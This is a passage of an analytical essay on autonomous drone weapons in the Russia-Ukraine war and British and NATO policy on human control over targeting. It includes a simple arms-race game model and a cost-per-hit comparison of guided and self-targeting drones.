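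In the Zaporizhzhia attack, Russian operators picked a petrol station in a city, and anyone who sends explosives to a working petrol station should expect to kill the people there. The software made a narrow choice within that decision and then flew the drone into a wall. *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), a Polish article from Spider's Web, therefore overstates the machine's role when it describes the attack as the first time a machine rather than a human decided to kill civilians. Kokhanovskyy's trial would be a far more serious example of machine choice, if it happened as he describes.

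### How common such attacks are

Several other weapons may belong on the list. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can find and strike infantry and 47 types of military equipment. The same article says Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously, though how far people are involved is unclear. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone selects its own targets, according to International Business Times, but Spider's Web reports that the V2U at first used AI only for the final approach. Fedorov has said that Ukraine tested a self-targeting drone with no radio link in strikes on occupied Crimea but has not mass produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

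Nobody publishes a count of attacks by drones that choose their own targets, but a rough upper limit is possible. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and that year its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features, equal to about 0.5 percent of production. Most of those features were aids such as target recognition and terminal guidance, so the share that could search for targets alone must have been smaller. The number of AI drones has surely grown a lot since then. But if 1 percent of two million drones a year attacked targets they had chosen themselves, they would make 20,000 attacks a year, or about 55 a day. At that rate, investigators would keep finding drones with computers and no antennas, and journalists would no longer be writing about single cases.

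So the share is probably well below 1 percent, excluding drones that intercept other drones. The biggest uncertainty comes from drones like the Saker Scout, which could attack with or without an operator's approval and leave no sign of which had happened. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews, quotes one person who said both armies have the capability but it is "not widely employed". The same person expected it to spread within 18 months. In November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* still described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as remotely controlled by humans. That description was too sweeping after Zaporizhzhia, but it is accurate for nearly all attacks.

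### Britain and NATO

Carns's remarks were part of a wider British debate about whether human involvement in choosing targets should become optional. The previous December, a senior military official had warned in a London lecture that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". In February the government began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems.

The British rule they were debating has required "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022, but that doesn't necessarily mean a person picks each target. Carns insisted that his view was consistent with the rule, and noted that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. That would be true of the original Brimstone. Britain might therefore change its practice considerably without changing the policy. It would be harder to take back its 2024 statement to the UN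 about not developing weapons without context-appropriate human involvement.

Britain has had a new government since then, but those who want to change its official position have not succeeded so far. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that the new government had committed further to its ambitions for military AI. But according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, has since told Parliament that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement.

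Other NATO countries are having the same argument, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that the allies have made their machines work together without agreeing on who may authorise them to kill. Suppose a British radar finds a target for an American launcher, and Britain requires a person's approval but the United States doesn't. Under the American rule, Britain would help with an attack it would have forbidden at home, while under the British rule the launcher may fire too late. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in a form that software can read before the allies field a shared system. This would expose the disagreement in advance, though governments would still have to decide whose rule applies.

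### The race as a game

The argument that rivals will force each other to remove people can be written as a simple game. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to keep a person choosing targets. Each starts with 3 points. A country that removes the person gains a military advantage of 2 at its rival's expense, but pays a cost of 1 in accidents, wasted weapons and attacks on the wrong people. The numbers are invented, and A's result comes first:

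| | B keeps the person | B removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the person** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes the person** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its person, A does better by removing its own (4 rather than 3). If B removes its person, A still does better by removing its own (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both remove the person and get 2, when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is how two governments that would both prefer human control could lose it.

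The result depends on the advantage being larger than the cost. Suppose the advantage is only 0.5 and the cost is still 1:

| | B keeps the person | B removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the person** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A removes the person** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by keeping the person, even if B makes the mistake of removing its own. Carns's point is that an enemy won't care about having a human in the loop. In this version of the game, that gives Britain no reason to copy the enemy unless Britain knows that the enemy's weapons work better as a result.

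Carns could answer that the advantage may depend on what the enemy does. A slow human decision might do little harm against piloted drones but be fatal against a swarm attacking from every side at once. Each country would then want to match the other, so both could safely keep people in charge as long as each trusted the other to do so. That trust is hard to build when the difference between a human-controlled weapon and an autonomous one is in the software. Petraeus says there is "no defence" against swarms at present, though he also says both armies are still trying to assemble them.

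The two countries may also differ in how much their software's mistakes matter to them. A government that cares little about killing civilians loses less when its software makes mistakes, so it may gain from removing the person when its opponent wouldn't. The game also treats all weapons alike, but a real army can remove the person from decisions about one kind of weapon and keep a person deciding for the rest.

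### What Ukraine gains by removing the person

Ukraine is the best place to test whether the advantage is real, because its army badly needs an advantage. A fair test compares a drone that chooses its own targets with one that has terminal guidance, since an army can use terminal guidance and still choose the target itself.

The searching drone does surprisingly badly on cost. In this example, a basic attack drone costs $400. Kirichenko reports that AI targeting can be added for as little as $25, but the example uses $100 for a sturdier system. An onboard computer like the Russian one, which sells for a few hundred dollars, adds $300. The success rates are rounded from CSIS figures, and the last row rests on the generous assumption that software finds the right target as reliably as a person does.

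| Type of drone | Price | Success rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers all the way | $400 | 15% | $2,667 |
| Person picks the target, software steers at the end | $500 | 75% | $667 |
| Software picks the target | $700 | 75% | $933 |

Nearly all the saving comes from guidance. Even if every searching drone hit its target, each hit would cost $700, slightly more than when a person chooses the target. The searching drone becomes cheaper only if heavy jamming pushes the guided drone's success rate below about 54 percent, or if computers get much cheaper, which they probably will. The table leaves out the pilots' time and lives.

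Those matter more than the price of a computer, but removing the person from the decision is only one way to save them. Fedorov's more immediate goal was to let pilots fly from anywhere in the country, which would protect them and leave them in control. Guidance also reduces the need for skilled pilots, because soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. One soldier could launch dozens of searching drones and walk away, which neither remote piloting nor guidance allows.

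Drones that search for their own targets are also dangerous to their own side. Analysts now describe the front as overlapping zones in which either army can kill anyone who moves, so there is often no clear line with only enemies beyond it. A drone that attacks everything it sees is safe to use only where there are no friendly soldiers, medics or ground robots. Ukrainian units already have trouble coordinating their jamming, which is simpler, and the commander of the country's drone forces says it frequently disrupts their own drones. A crew that doesn't know when its neighbours are jamming may not know where their searching drones are either. In The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*, a man identified only as Vadym says of an automatic mode that "we can turn it on" but that his team needs more experience to know when it is safe.

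An error may also hit a friendly country. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after jamming had confused them. If that theory is right, jamming made autonomy more dangerous in this case, even though it is the main reason given for making drones autonomous.

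The evidence on decoys is mixed. CSIS finds that recognition software can spot some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that new types confuse it and engineers have to keep retraining it. According to Spider's Web, people in Zaporizhzhia have started putting plastic covers around propane tanks so that Russian software won't recognise them. A cover would be unlikely to fool a pilot who knew where the tanks were, and it costs far less than retraining a model.

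Finally, Ukraine may run short of targets before it runs short of pilots. Two million drones a year is about 38,000 a week, or roughly three for every asset Avengers can identify. If 15 percent of attacks succeeded, three drones would average about half a hit on each asset, so more attacks would be very useful. At 75 percent, they would average more than two hits, and the army would have drones to spare. The comparison is crude because many of those drones only do reconnaissance and Avengers probably counts the same tank more than once. But it suggests that once guidance works well, finding targets becomes the harder problem. Soldiers on both sides spend most of their time hidden, and a reconnaissance drone that can stay up longer and come back is better at finding them than a one-way drone with a small battery.

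The advantage of removing human approval is clearest for interceptors. Incoming drones are fast and numerous, they have nobody aboard, and there are few friendly aircraft nearby to hit by mistake. For these reasons, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks without individual approval. But according to Outlook India, the defence ministry announced another new generation of interceptors in June whose operator selects the target and orders the attack before the software does the rest. Long-range strikes are another plausible case, because a pilot may be unable to control a drone over Crimea. In most attacks near the front, the advantage over a guided drone looks small or even negative, which would explain why Ukraine's army has mostly kept pilots in the decision despite strong reasons to remove them.

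Many of the pilots agree, for moral reasons as much as practical ones. Kirichenko quotes two who would let software help with targeting but want a person to identify the target first.

Recognition software is improving quickly, and a searching drone that reliably told Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones would weaken the case for keeping a person in the decision. The Small Wars Journal article on Kokhanovskyy's claim warns that commanders who are losing people could start switching on an autonomous mode already in their drones without waiting for any government to decide, and official rules would catch up later. The Pentagon's targeting manual of April 2026, which tells officers to expect AI to start some actions while people watch, would make that easier to accept.

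### Control over an area instead of a shot

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that people will keep control by limiting the weapon to a certain area, time and type of target instead of choosing each target themselves. The British Army's Project NYX, for example, is developing drones to accompany Apache helicopters and make their own decisions within a mission's limits. The project calls this "command rather than control", according to the UK government's *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances*. But for now, people will continue to make every decision that results in the use of weapons, according to the UK government's *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones*.

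Setting an area, a time and a target type limits an attack, so it can be a real form of human control. How much control it gives depends on how well the person knows what is inside those limits. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* contrasts a tethered sea mine in a declared minefield with an autonomous system in a crowded city. Whoever lays the mine can predict fairly confidently what it will sink because ships have been warned to stay away, but nobody can give a city that kind of warning.

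A practical test is to ask the commander, before launch, to list what the weapon might hit. The list is short over a desert that holds only enemy tanks. The commander in Kokhanovskyy's trial could have said only that the drones would kill whoever was there. That might be acceptable if reconnaissance had shown that only Russian soldiers were there and none was trying to surrender, but the drones couldn't report what they found and nobody could recall them. A larger area or a longer search makes the list longer and the commander's information more out of date.

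Zaporizhzhia is a strange case under this test because the Russian operators had quite a lot of control. They chose one petrol station and knew roughly what their drone would look for. More human control over the last few seconds would probably have changed only which part of the station the drone aimed at.
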